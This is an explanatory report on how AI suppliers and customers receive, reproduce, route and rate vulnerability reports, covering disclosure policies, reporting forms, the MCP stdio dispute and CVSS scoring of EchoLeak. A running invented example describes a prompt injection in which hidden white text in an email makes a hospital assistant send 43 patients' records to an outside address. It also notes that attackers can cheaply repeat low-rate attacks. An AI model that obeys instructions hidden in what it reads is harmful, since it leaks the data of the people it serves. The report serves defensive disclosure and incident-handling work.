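# How AI suppliers and their customers handle vulnerability reports and incidents

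## The parties, the terms and one running example

When an AI system has a weakness that someone could abuse, or has already done damage, its supplier and the organisations that use it must between them receive the report, judge how serious the problem is, warn the people at risk, stop the harm and fix the cause. Software companies have developed roles and routines for this work over several decades. Companies that sell AI systems (chatbots, coding assistants, programs that read documents and act on them) mostly start from the same routines, which only partly suit them.

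A *supplier* is a company that provides an AI model, or a product containing one, to others. A *customer* is an organisation that buys or builds on such a system and is responsible for its use. *Affected third parties* are people who are harmed by an AI system but have no contract with its supplier. A *finder* is anyone who discovers and reports a flaw, whether a researcher, a customer, a user or another company.

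### Who supplies whom

An AI product often passes through four organisations. A model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral, trains a large model. A cloud platform, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, runs the model on its own machines and resells access to it. A software company builds a product around the model. It writes the standing instructions (the *system prompt*), connects the model to data and decides what actions the model may trigger. A bank, school or hospital then buys the product and offers it to its staff or the public. Some chains are shorter because the software company buys directly from the developer or the bank builds its own product. Others are longer. The healthcare app in *AI Supply Chains* (2025), whose maker adapts another organisation's language model with further training, has at least four contributors, not counting those who supplied the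 computing power or the data behind the original model.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) covers the wider industry using public documents. Starting from 36 large model providers, the researchers searched the web month by month and had a language model extract business relationships from over 13,000 news articles, press releases and company posts. The resulting map links about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 without those that rarely appear. It looks more like a network with loops than a chain. The map is densest around the big developers and leaves out private deals, so it tends to miss links such as a contract between a hospital and its software company.

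Supplier and customer are therefore roles in a particular transaction, and one company can hold both. Brimsted (2025), in *AI, Data and Breaches*, a lawyer's guide for suppliers and customers, points out that a firm selling an AI service may also be buying from the maker of a general-purpose model. Suppose a company sells a tax helper that runs on another company's model. If a user finds that the helper displays other people's tax returns, the company is the supplier, and the accountants who bought the helper are waiting for the company's explanation. If the model's developer changes the model a month later and the helper starts to misread dates, the company is the customer and has to wait for the developer's explanation.

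The meaning of "deployer" varies between sources. CERT/CC, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, uses it for whoever has to install a patch or take other remedial action, which will often be the hospital. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses it for the organisation that adapts a trained model to a specific use, which will often be the software company. According to the same paper, users understand best what they want the system for, and so what goes wrong if it fails, but they may not know about failure modes that someone further up the chain has already identified. Putting every duty on one party would therefore make it answer for matters outside its knowledge and control.

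### The hospital

An invented example illustrates these positions. A Dutch hospital buys an appointment assistant from a software company. The assistant runs on a *hosted model*, which stays on the machines of the laboratory that developed it. The software company reaches the model over the internet through an API (application programming interface), a channel by which one program calls another. It buys access to the model directly from the laboratory, with no cloud platform between them. The assistant reads the mailbox that patients write to, looks up their appointments and records, and replies from the hospital's address.

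At 23:52 on a Monday, an email arrives asking in ordinary Dutch to move an appointment. Below the request, the email also contains an instruction in white letters on a white background, directing the assistant to collect the records of everyone with an appointment the next day and send them to an address outside the hospital. At 23:54 the assistant sends the records of 43 patients to that address. A clerk notices the message in the sent mail at 8:40 on Tuesday.

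This is a *prompt injection*, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads. People often confuse it with a *jailbreak*, an input that makes a model produce something its supplier meant it to refuse. The person who jailbreaks a chatbot is normally its user, but in the hospital example the users did nothing unusual and the attacker never had an account.

The software company is the hospital's supplier and the laboratory's customer. The hospital and the laboratory have no contract with each other. The 43 patients are affected third parties.

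### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability, incident

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the existing forms for reporting AI problems and built a common one, which required defining its terms. Those definitions, slightly shortened, apply to the hospital as follows.

| Term | Definition in FLARE-AI | In the hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a policy, written or unwritten, on safety, security or other undesirable effects | The assistant treats text in incoming mail as orders |
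| Hazard | "A set of conditions that may lead to an incident"; a safety engineer's word | The assistant cannot reliably tell apart two patients with the same name |
| Vulnerability | The same words as for hazard; a security professional's word | Any stranger can write an email that the assistant will obey |
| Incident | "A real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss, or policy violations" | 43 records leave on Monday night |

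The definitions of hazard and vulnerability overlap completely. Longpre and colleagues' table separates them only by which profession uses each word, so by that table the obedient assistant is both. Their form is better, because it asks whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The second question distinguishes the two terms. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to break a system's security, while a hazard can cause harm without an adversary, for example when two patients share the name J. de Vries.

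Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" as the broadest of the four terms and take reports of incidents through the same form. A flaw is a condition, whereas an incident is an event. If the hospital blocks the outside address on Tuesday morning, that leak is over, but the flaw remains and the next email can name another address.

Security teams use a narrower definition. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, a vulnerability must harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product or break a security policy, and a condition with no security impact should not count. The hospital's case clearly qualifies because the patients lost confidentiality, but many jailbreaks do not. If someone persuades a chatbot to write abuse, the chatbot has broken its supplier's safety policy, so it has a flaw. A person with bad intent can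 plainly use that flaw, but nobody has gained access to anything. A report of it may therefore qualify under Longpre's form but be rejected by a security team, with each definition applied correctly.

### Coordinated disclosure

*Coordinated disclosure* means reporting a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, then publishing it after a fix or an agreed date. A public warning without a remedy can help attackers more than defenders. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes the process for software. A finder reports the flaw to the supplier, the supplier checks that the report is genuine and ranks it against its other work, engineers prepare a fix, everyone publishes, and customers install the fix. If the supplier does not answer, or if the flaw affects many suppliers at once, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in to find the right contacts and coordinate the parties. Until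 publication, the parties observe an *embargo*, an agreed period of silence. Leaks become more likely as the embargo lengthens and as more parties join. At publication, the vulnerability ideally gets a CVE identifier, a public reference number that lets everyone be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The CVE Program authorises organisations to issue these numbers, and the one closest to the product, often its supplier, gets the first chance to do so.

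Coordinated disclosure developed around security vulnerabilities. In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a counterpart for flaws in machine-learning models generally. They argued that reporting of AI harms was ad hoc and that these flaws differ from software vulnerabilities.

### Why AI systems strain these routines

A supplier of ordinary software can usually replay a reported attack to see whether it works. A language model typically picks each word at random from a list weighted by probability, so the same email may succeed once and fail the next time. Suppose the hidden text works one time in twenty and each attempt is independent. Ten replays will then all fail about 60% of the time, and an engineer needs 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once. A supplier that closes a report after three failed attempts has therefore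 learned very little about whether the attack works. The engineer also can't simply inspect the model to find out. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* describes AI systems as opaque even to their developers, and product makers build in models that they cannot inspect as they would source code.

Then there is the matter of where the fault lies. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) separates the parts of an AI system that people engineered (programs) from the parts that it learned (the model), and the hospital's leak could have its origin on either side, or on both:

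- *Weights.* The numbers that training produced may not have taught the model to keep text it should obey apart from text it should only read.
- *System prompt.* The software company may never have told the model to treat emails as information.
- *Filter.* A program that screens inputs for attacks, if the laboratory or the software company runs one, missed this email.
- *Application code.* The product passed invisible text to the model, then sent the message without checking the recipient.
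- *Permissions.* The hospital gave the assistant access to full patient records when the appointment list might have been enough.

Each of these five belongs mainly to one party, and all of them can be true together. Who is responsible for numbering and publishing the vulnerability depends on which one counts as the cause. According to minutes of the CVE Board, the working group drafting AI guidance for the CVE Program holds that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software and so has a stake in the answer, goes further and wants CVE identifiers generally kept to applications and frameworks. It argues that a model's susceptibility to hostile input is a statistical property that application designers have to work around. But thousands of products can inherit one model's weakness, and none of their makers can retrain the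 model.

The CVE Program already has a rule for products that are vulnerable because of how they use another product. If the other product can be used securely, each insecure use gets its own identifier; otherwise, a single identifier covers them all. An assistant that reads mail from strangers, sees every patient record and can write to any address may have no secure form. With the same model, an assistant that can only reply to addresses on the patient list is far safer. If that restricted design counts as a secure way to use the model, the vulnerability is in the software company's product, whatever one thinks of the laboratory's model. The program also forbids refusing an identifier merely because the technology is AI or runs in the cloud.

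The cause can also matter in data-protection law. Brimsted notes that if a system produces false information about a person, such as a corrupted medical scan, whether this is a personal data breach may depend on whether a security breach or a model error caused it.

A hosted model can also change without its customers choosing the change. With ordinary software, a customer decides when to move to a new version and can test it first. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that providers of hosted language models update weights, safety policies and the systems that serve requests without changing the address that customers call. The system prompt can change as well. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes three incidents in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, that occurred after rogue employees or bad updates changed its system prompt.

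The best measurement of how often this happens comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). The researchers queried 189 hosted endpoints (the addresses at which customers reach a model) every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to its next word, which shift when the model changes. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, at seven of the ten providers. Nobody outside the providers could confirm them. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. Changes on about one endpoint in seven over four months are not constant, but they are enough to spoil an investigation. When the software company replays Monday's email on Tuesday, it may be testing a different model from the one that sent the records. On the other hand, a supplier that runs the model itself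 can repair it for everyone at once, without waiting for hospitals to install anything.

### Who holds which logs, and who can switch off what

In the hospital's case the records and the switches are spread over all three organisations.

| Party | Logs it holds | What it can switch off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital | The attacker's email and the message that left; mail-server records; access records of the appointment and patient systems | The assistant's access to the mailbox and the patient records; outgoing mail to the outside address; the whole assistant, for this hospital only |
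| Software company | The text that its application sent to the model; the actions the model requested and the application carried out; versions of the code and the system prompt | The assistant's ability to send mail; the whole product, for one hospital or for all |
| Laboratory | Time, size and model version of each request; prompts and outputs, unless the contract provides for *zero data retention* (the supplier does not store them); its own changes to the model and filters | The software company's access to the model; a particular model version, for every customer that uses it |

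The hospital can see that an email came in and 43 records went out, but not why one led to the other. The software company can see that the model requested the records and then requested the outgoing message. The laboratory may hold the same exchange as one request among a great many, and cannot tell which addresses belong to the hospital. Because the model had to read the records to act on them, the software company's logs now contain further copies of the leaked data, and the laboratory's may too.

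The ways to shut off the assistant differ mostly in how much else they shut off. If the hospital withdraws the assistant's access on Tuesday morning, its staff go back to answering appointment mail by hand. If the laboratory cuts off the software company, every other buyer loses the product too, including those who have never received a hostile email. Brimsted advises supplier and customer to agree in advance when one must tell the other about a suspected incident and how each will support the other's investigation. The hospital can write such terms into its contract with the software company. For anything that only the laboratory knows, the hospital depends on the terms the software company negotiated for itself with the laboratory.

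## What a report must contain and which reports a supplier accepts

When the clerk notices the strange message, the hospital becomes a finder as well as a customer, because it knows about a flaw that the software company and the laboratory may not have heard of. What happens to its report depends on the supplier's *intake*, the process in which the supplier receives and acknowledges the report, tries to reproduce the behaviour, works out whose component is at fault, passes the report to people who can change that component, and tells the finder what it has decided.

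### Reaching the right desk

Large suppliers keep separate channels for different problems. A *security channel* takes reports of vulnerabilities, often through a bug bounty platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which collects the reports and handles rewards for valid ones. A *safety channel* takes reports of the model itself behaving harmfully, such as when it gives dangerous medical advice or is jailbroken. An *abuse channel* takes reports of people misusing the service, such as an account that generates large numbers of phishing emails.

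People who find flaws have trouble working out where to report them. In their work on FLARE-AI, which included a survey of 12 reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three separate email addresses, and that many AI researchers did not know OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed. Google's AI bounty programme lists four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three, and it directs reports of content violations elsewhere.

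Suppose the hospital fills in a form meant for offensive content. The reviewer sees names and appointment times in the outgoing message, finds nothing offensive and closes the report. Or suppose a mother writes to a security address because a homework chatbot told her son how to live on 400 calories a day. The engineer on duty finds no stolen data or broken login and closes that report too. Both are following their own rules. An effective remedy is for whoever receives another team's report to transfer it and tell the finder, instead of rejecting it.

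Many AI suppliers publish no channel for vulnerability reports. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors from the product lists of the market research firm Gartner. They checked bounty platforms, web search results and the contact files that websites can publish for security researchers. For 96 vendors (36%) they found nothing, not even an email address for security reports. Another 40% paid for valid reports, 16% had a policy but paid nothing, and 8% gave only a contact. The share with no channel was 8% among model developers and 68% among companies selling data science and machine-learning platforms. The researchers may have missed a few channels, but someone trying to report a vulnerability would have missed them too.

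The hospital is better placed than someone without a contract because it can insist that its contract name a person to contact and a telephone number. It should also insist that each report receive an acknowledgement with a reference number, the name of whoever is handling it and the date of the next message. Vendors' public policies often lack a timetable. Piao and colleagues found one in 31% of the policies that don't mention AI and 65% of those that do, with commitments ranging from "within 90 days" to "as soon as possible". They did not measure how many vendors keep these commitments.

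### What the recipient needs to know

Software projects usually ask for little information in a vulnerability report. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Its *Security Policy* for the Python code asks for a description, steps to reproduce the problem, its potential impact and, if the finder has one, a suggested fix. These details are enough when the maintainers can run the same code as the finder.

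For a hosted model it is not enough. Between June and August 2025 Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and the bounty platforms. The developers wanted four facts from a finder:

- the model;
- its version;
- the access route, meaning the developer's own website, the API or another company's product;
- the finder's location.

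The name "Claude" covers several model families, each with versions and modes, and people reach them through Anthropic's website, the API or products such as the code editor Cursor. Each product can add its own system prompt, tools and filters, so the same prompt may succeed by one route and fail by another. Location also matters because of local law. Most forms in the survey record only the model's name, or leave the other details to a free-text box.

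The hospital can't supply all four. It knows which product it bought but may not know which model the product uses, so companies further up the supply chain have to add the missing details to its report.

| Item | From the hospital | Added by the software company before it forwards the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | An incoming email made the assistant send 43 records to an outside address | The actions the model requested, in order |
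| Time | Received 23:52, sent 23:54, with the time zone | Identifiers of the model requests between those times |
| System | Product name and hospital account | Model, version and settings; access by API |
| Location | Netherlands | Region of the servers, if known |
| How to reproduce it | The original email, saved as a file | The full text sent to the model, with invented patients in place of real ones |
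| How often | Once, and roughly how many emails the assistant has handled | Successes and attempts in replay |
| Who knows | Whether the hospital has told anyone else or plans to publish | Whether other hospitals show the same pattern |

A screenshot of the email would not capture the white text that contains the attack. The saved file still contains a working attack, so a supplier that uses a language model to sort incoming reports exposes that model to a prompt injection.

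Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need the information in the last row, whether a flaw is already public, to decide what to handle first. Only two of the surveyed forms, CERT/CC's and Google's, have a field for it.

Longer forms help the recipient but discourage the finder. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has 7 fields, 4 of them compulsory. The form used by MITRE ATLAS, a project that catalogues attacks on AI systems, has 53. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, requires 18 to 20 fields. Only 3 of the 12 systems let a finder stay anonymous. FLARE-AI, the common form that came out of the consultation, has 6 compulsory fields, which a clerk can complete, and up to 30 in all, which let a researcher add detail. It shows finders only the fields that fit their earlier answers.

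A report must never include sexual images of children that an AI system has produced, because a finder may commit an offence merely by possessing them. Only one of the 12 reporting systems, the AI Incident Database, gave finders guidance on this. FLARE-AI blocks such submissions and directs the finder to the appropriate authorities.

### Why a few failed replays prove little

Engineers now have to make the assistant misbehave again. Let *p* be the chance that the attack works on one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the attack at least once, an engineer needs that number to fall to 0.05, which gives

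n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The engineer needs 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of reproducing an attack that works 2% of the time (ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3, rounded up). At a 20% success rate the engineer needs 14 attempts, and at 0.5% the engineer needs 598.

An engineer can also use the formula in reverse. After *n* failures and no success, it rules out (at the same 95% level) only success rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Three failures rule out attacks that work more than 63% of the time, and ten rule out those that work more than 26% of the time. Ten failures therefore don't rule out an attack that works one time in five, and an engineer who closed a report of such an attack as "not reproducible" would be dismissing a serious vulnerability.

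A 2% success rate is not negligible, because an attacker can send 149 emails at almost no cost and have a 95% chance that at least one succeeds.

The finder should report a count, such as 4 successes in 200 attempts, and the supplier should treat it as rough, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. If it is 0.5%, an engineer who stops after 149 attempts will miss the attack almost half the time. These figures assume that the engineer tests the same version, by the same route and with the same settings as the finder.

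Replaying an attack 149 times is easy when a program can check whether each attempt succeeded. In the hospital's case, an attempt succeeds if any message goes to an address that isn't on the patient list. Bad medical advice is harder to test for because someone has to read every answer.

Five vendors in Piao and colleagues' sample refuse AI reports that lack reproducibility; Meta's policy excludes behaviour that "cannot consistently be reproduced". There is a good reason for such rules, because anyone can send a screenshot of one odd answer, and a team that investigated every screenshot would have no time for other work. But a flaw with a 2% success rate never reproduces consistently, however well the finder has measured it. If suppliers asked for the number of successes and attempts, they could reject single screenshots and still accept measured flaws. A supplier that still can't find the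 flaw should reply with its own count, such as "0 of 149 on this version", so the finder can check it.

### Whose flaw it is, and who else has it

The software company can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. It can rewrite the system prompt, strip invisible text from the email, or send the email to the model without the rest of the product. If the model alone still follows hidden text despite clear instructions not to, the laboratory needs the report. Whatever the tests show, the software company needs to fix its own application, which sent the message without checking the recipient. It has no reason to settle who is to blame before forwarding the report.

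Piao and colleagues recommend that makers of AI applications either forward reports to the model's developer or disclose which models they depend on and point finders to the right policy. Forwarding matters because model developers are better prepared. Among them, 48% name AI flaws or AI products in their policies, compared with 18% of the whole sample.

Some policies that refuse vulnerability reports tell finders where to send them instead. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for its sample servers, which exist only for teaching, does not accept reports about that code and directs finders to the libraries that developers build on. Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group checks questions that fit no single library and passes them to the group responsible.

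Several suppliers' models can also share a flaw, since developers train on similar data with similar methods. A jailbreak that works on one chatbot may work on its competitors', and the finder then has to locate and fill in a different form for each supplier. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw. Suppliers also don't always respond to reports. Piao and colleagues describe researchers who warned several makers of commercial language software that a single invisible change to a text could mislead their models. The researchers got little response, and most of the makers did not fix the flaw at the time.

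When someone reports a flaw in one of the official libraries of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), that library's maintainers check whether the others share it. Under the project's policy, they then coordinate so that fixes and warnings can come out together, because publishing one fix shows attackers where to look in the other libraries. This is easier than coordination between competing suppliers, because the libraries belong to one project and no maintainer loses a sale by warning another.

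FLARE-AI tries to do this across rival companies. The finder completes one form, and the system turns it into a machine-readable file. It then suggests recipients based on the models the finder named and the kind of flaw. These can be developers, coordinators such as CERT/CC, or incident databases. The finder chooses who gets the report, or downloads the file and sends nothing. The system keeps no copy unless the finder chooses to send one.

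This design removes the duplicated forms, but it doesn't oblige any recipient to act, and sending a report to more recipients makes a leak more likely. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers test prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, but have not yet measured whether the system produces more reports or faster fixes.

### Which flaws suppliers accept

A supplier that has reproduced a flaw and found its owner can still decline the report as outside the policy's scope. Only 48 of the 264 vendors mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues counted how many of those 48 vendors' policies accept each type of AI flaw and how many exclude it.

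| Type of flaw | Accept | Exclude | Share accepting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages come from small samples. The 27%, for example, is 3 of the 11 policies that mention jailbreaks. The policies also date from August 2025 or earlier, and vendors were rewriting them quickly. Still, the order shows that vendors accept reports describing a familiar security failure, such as one customer reading another's data, and are more reluctant when a report describes a technique or a bad answer. The hospital should therefore lead with "an outside party obtained 43 patient records" and mention prompt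 injection afterwards. Both descriptions are true, but some policies exclude prompt injection, and none in the study excluded unauthorized access to data.

The reasons for refusal vary in quality. Eight vendors wanted a demonstrable impact, and seven classed the reported behaviour as expected. Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that complete prevention may be infeasible. OpenAI excludes model safety issues from its bounty programme because they are not standalone flaws that can be "fixed directly". That is a fair reason not to pay a bounty for each one, but a poor reason to stop collecting them. Harmful content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to vendors in their sample, and just 5% of vendors took such problems as reportable flaws. (News coverage feeds the incident database, so it probably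 overstates the share of visible, embarrassing failures.)

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. The 46 *proactive* vendors (17%) state how to report AI flaws. They include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, though OpenAI at the time sent such reports to a separate channel without rewards. The 115 *silent* vendors (44%) have a way to report flaws but do not mention AI. The other 103 (39%) are called *restrictive*, which is misleading for most of them, because 96 have no reporting channel and only 7 refuse AI reports outright.

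A supplier may accept reports of AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor's policy did not, yet Cursor had fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run code on a user's machine. A finder could not have learned from the policy that Cursor would fix such a flaw.

### "This is intended"

In April 2026, a dispute over MCP raised the question of whether a reported behaviour can be a flaw if the designers intended it. An AI application that uses MCP connects to small programs called servers. In one mode, *stdio*, the application starts the server on its own computer by running a command from its configuration. Anyone who can edit that configuration can therefore choose what the computer runs.

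OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described products in which a stranger could do so. Some let anyone submit a configuration through a web page without logging in. In the coding tool Windsurf, it was enough for the assistant to read hidden text, with no click from the user. The firm ran commands on six live platforms, sent more than 30 reports to the affected projects and obtained CVE identifiers for products including LiteLLM and Windsurf. It also asked Anthropic, which created MCP, to fix the problem at its source by making the official libraries run only approved commands. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected".

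The case for Anthropic's answer is stronger than that one word suggests. Starting a program means running its code, and the project's policy states that stdio "is not a sandbox". If an application lets strangers choose the command, the fault is in the application. Cantina, a security firm, also places the fault at the point where a product lets a model, a user or a writable file influence the command. Other suppliers agreed. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post, quotes LangChain, whose software many AI applications use, as saying that the application's author is responsible for checking untrusted input. OX Security's findings also weaken the case for its remedy, since the researchers got around a list of approved commands in Upsonic, one of the products they listed.

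OX Security's best argument is that so many teams made the same mistake. Its list names ten products, and only three had a patch when it was published. A safer default in the official libraries would have protected the other seven without waiting for each maker to act. Forkast reports that US National Security Agency guidance in May 2026 and a joint advisory with CISA in June both treated the stdio mode as a structural risk.

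The record calls for some caution, partly because OX Security sells protection against this flaw. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* points out that Anthropic has put only the word "expected" on record, and that the fuller defence, in which Anthropic considers stdio a secure default, comes from OX Security's account. It is also unclear whether the decision was Anthropic's alone, because Tom's Hardware reports that the company had donated MCP to a Linux Foundation body the previous December.

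A similar dispute arose in 2023 over Ray, an open-source program for spreading AI work across many computers. Researchers reported that anyone who could reach its job-submission interface could run code on the machines. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a vulnerability because it had instructed users in the documentation to run Ray only inside a strictly controlled network. Many users had not done so, and attackers later broke into exposed Ray servers.

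When a supplier replies that a reported behavior is intended, it confirms that the code does what its designers wanted, but not that customers can use the product safely or know how to. The supplier can reasonably blame a single team for misusing a feature, but if ten teams misuse it, the default is part of the problem, and the supplier should change it or at least put the conditions for safe use where nobody can miss them. For example, the software company might tell the hospital that it meant the assistant to write to any address, because patients often ask for replies to go to a relative. That explains the design, but the hospital never agreed to let the contents of a stranger's email determine the address.

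### Legal protection for the finder

A finder who tests someone else's system can break the supplier's terms of use or a law against unauthorised access. A *safe harbour* clause is the supplier's promise not to take legal action against finders who act in good faith and follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in 18% of the others. Among the policies that don't mention AI, 36% had a clause telling finders to obey the law, and three quarters of these clauses named no specific statute. The same worry about legal risk came up when Longpre and colleagues tested their report form. People thought the heading "Policy violations" looked like a confession by the finder, so the team changed it to "Potential policy violations".

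A safe harbour binds only the company that grants it. If a researcher tests the hospital's assistant with the software company's permission, neither the hospital nor the laboratory has agreed to the test, and no supplier can make promises for prosecutors or for the patients whose records turn up in it. The researcher would do better to work on a test copy with invented patient records, which the software company is the obvious one to provide.

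Customers need this protection too, although they seldom think of themselves as finders. On Tuesday afternoon, the hospital's IT staff may want to send the assistant a few hostile emails to check whether it is still vulnerable. The software company's terms may forbid that, and so may the laboratory's terms for the model. The IT staff can start that afternoon without calling a lawyer if the purchase contract permits such tests, specifies which copy of the system they may test, and requires the software company to get the laboratory's consent.

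## How severity is rated

Once the software company has reproduced the hospital's attack, it has to decide whether to call in its engineers tonight or schedule the repair for next month. Suppliers usually decide by giving the problem a severity, either a word such as "critical" or a number out of ten. People use "severity" to mean three different things, and much disagreement about ratings comes from mixing them up. *Potential severity* is how much damage a flaw could do if somebody made full use of it. *Likelihood of exploitation* is the chance that somebody will exploit the flaw. *Incident severity* is how much damage an event has done so far.

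Suppose the hospital's assistant can open the records of 80,000 patients.

| Moment | Potential severity of the flaw | Likelihood of exploitation | Incident severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday noon | Very high, since any of 80,000 records could leave | Unknown; an attempt costs one email | None |
| Tuesday, 8:40 | Very high | Certain, because it has happened | 43 records gone, assistant still running |
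| Friday, after the software company restricts replies to patients' own addresses | Much lower | Low | Worse than on Tuesday, because one of the 43 has found her diagnosis on a website |

By Friday the flaw is nearly harmless, but the incident is at its worst. The assistant also sometimes confuses two patients called J. de Vries. A security team would give this flaw a low rating because an attacker gains little from it, but the incident is grave if the wrong Mr de Vries reads that he may stop taking his blood thinner.

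### Microsoft's scale for AI flaws

Microsoft's security team rates AI flaws using the company's published guidelines, *Microsoft Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*. The four grades (Critical, Important, Moderate and Low) mainly reflect potential severity, though the team also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. The current tables have two categories. *Inference manipulation* covers attacks that change a model's response to a request without changing the model. *Inferential information disclosure* covers attacks that use a model's answers to work out secrets about its training data, its design or other people's inputs.

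| Attack | What moves the grade | Grades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection, or a small alteration to a valid input, that takes another user's data or acts with that user's privileges | Whether the victim has to do anything | Critical with no click, Important with one or more |
| Copying a model through its answers | How confidential the model is | Critical, Important or Low |
| Reconstructing training records, or inferring a sensitive fact about a person in them | How confidential the data are | Important, Moderate or Low |
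| Finding out whether a record was in the training data, or what the data were like overall | How confidential the data are | Moderate or Low |
| Extracting another user's inputs | How confidential the inputs are | Important or Low |

The hospital's case would be Critical on this scale because the attacker obtained other people's data without any employee clicking on anything. The same flaw would be Important if the product had shown a clerk the outgoing message and waited for her to press "send". The grade doesn't depend on the number of victims, so a leak of one confidential record is rated the same as a leak of 80,000. That is defensible when rating a flaw, because the number depends on what each customer connects to the product, but it makes the scale useless for rating an incident.

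Microsoft has revised the scale since introducing it in 2023 in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. The 2023 version had a third category for tampering with a model during training. It also listed system prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability, which Microsoft's current page no longer does. It left out many jailbreaks because flaws were not in scope if only the attacker saw the manipulated response.

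Microsoft has a separate list of eleven categories of harmful content, including self-harm, hate speech, election falsehoods and help with chemical or biological weapons. It classes reports of such content as in or out of scope for investigation and gives them no severity rating "at this stage". Its staff consider how detailed the response was, whether the information was already available and how the user obtained it. An insult and new information about a nerve agent could therefore both be in scope, and the published scale doesn't show which Microsoft would handle first. Its staff presumably put the nerve agent first, but customers can't see what rule they use or where a case such as bad medical advice would rank.

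### CVSS, and how EchoLeak got 9.3

Most of the software industry uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, a non-profit association of security teams. CVSS turns the answers to a few multiple-choice questions into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10 Critical.

EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, is the best-known example of an AI flaw with such a score. It was a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's mail and documents. An outsider could make Copilot disclose information without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time it published the record in June 2025. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, reproduces the official record, including Microsoft's CVSS 3.1 answers and the different ones from the National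 Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards institute NIST.

| Question | Microsoft | NVD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack vector (AV): from where can the attacker strike? | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity (AC): do special conditions have to hold? | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges required (PR): does the attacker need an account? | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
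| User interaction (UI): must somebody else do something? | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Scope (S): does the damage reach beyond the vulnerable component's own security boundary? | Changed (yes) | Unchanged (no) |
| Confidentiality (C): how much information leaks? | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Integrity (I): how much can the attacker alter? | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Availability (A): how much stops working? | None (0) | None (0) |

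The copy of the record at GCVE abbreviates each answer, with AV:N for a network attack, for example, and S:C for a changed scope. The first four weights measure how easy the attack is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The confidentiality, integrity and availability weights combine into one figure, which then goes into the impact formula for a changed scope:

Combined loss = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

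Impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

For a changed scope, CVSS adds the two results, multiplies by 1.08 and rounds up to one decimal:

Score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3

With NVD's answers, the combined loss is 0.56, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595, and there is no multiplier. The sum is 7.48, so NVD's score is 7.5. Microsoft rates EchoLeak Critical, while NVD rates it High. The scope answer accounts for most of the difference. Changing only NVD's scope answer raises its score to 8.6, while changing only its integrity answer raises it to 8.2.

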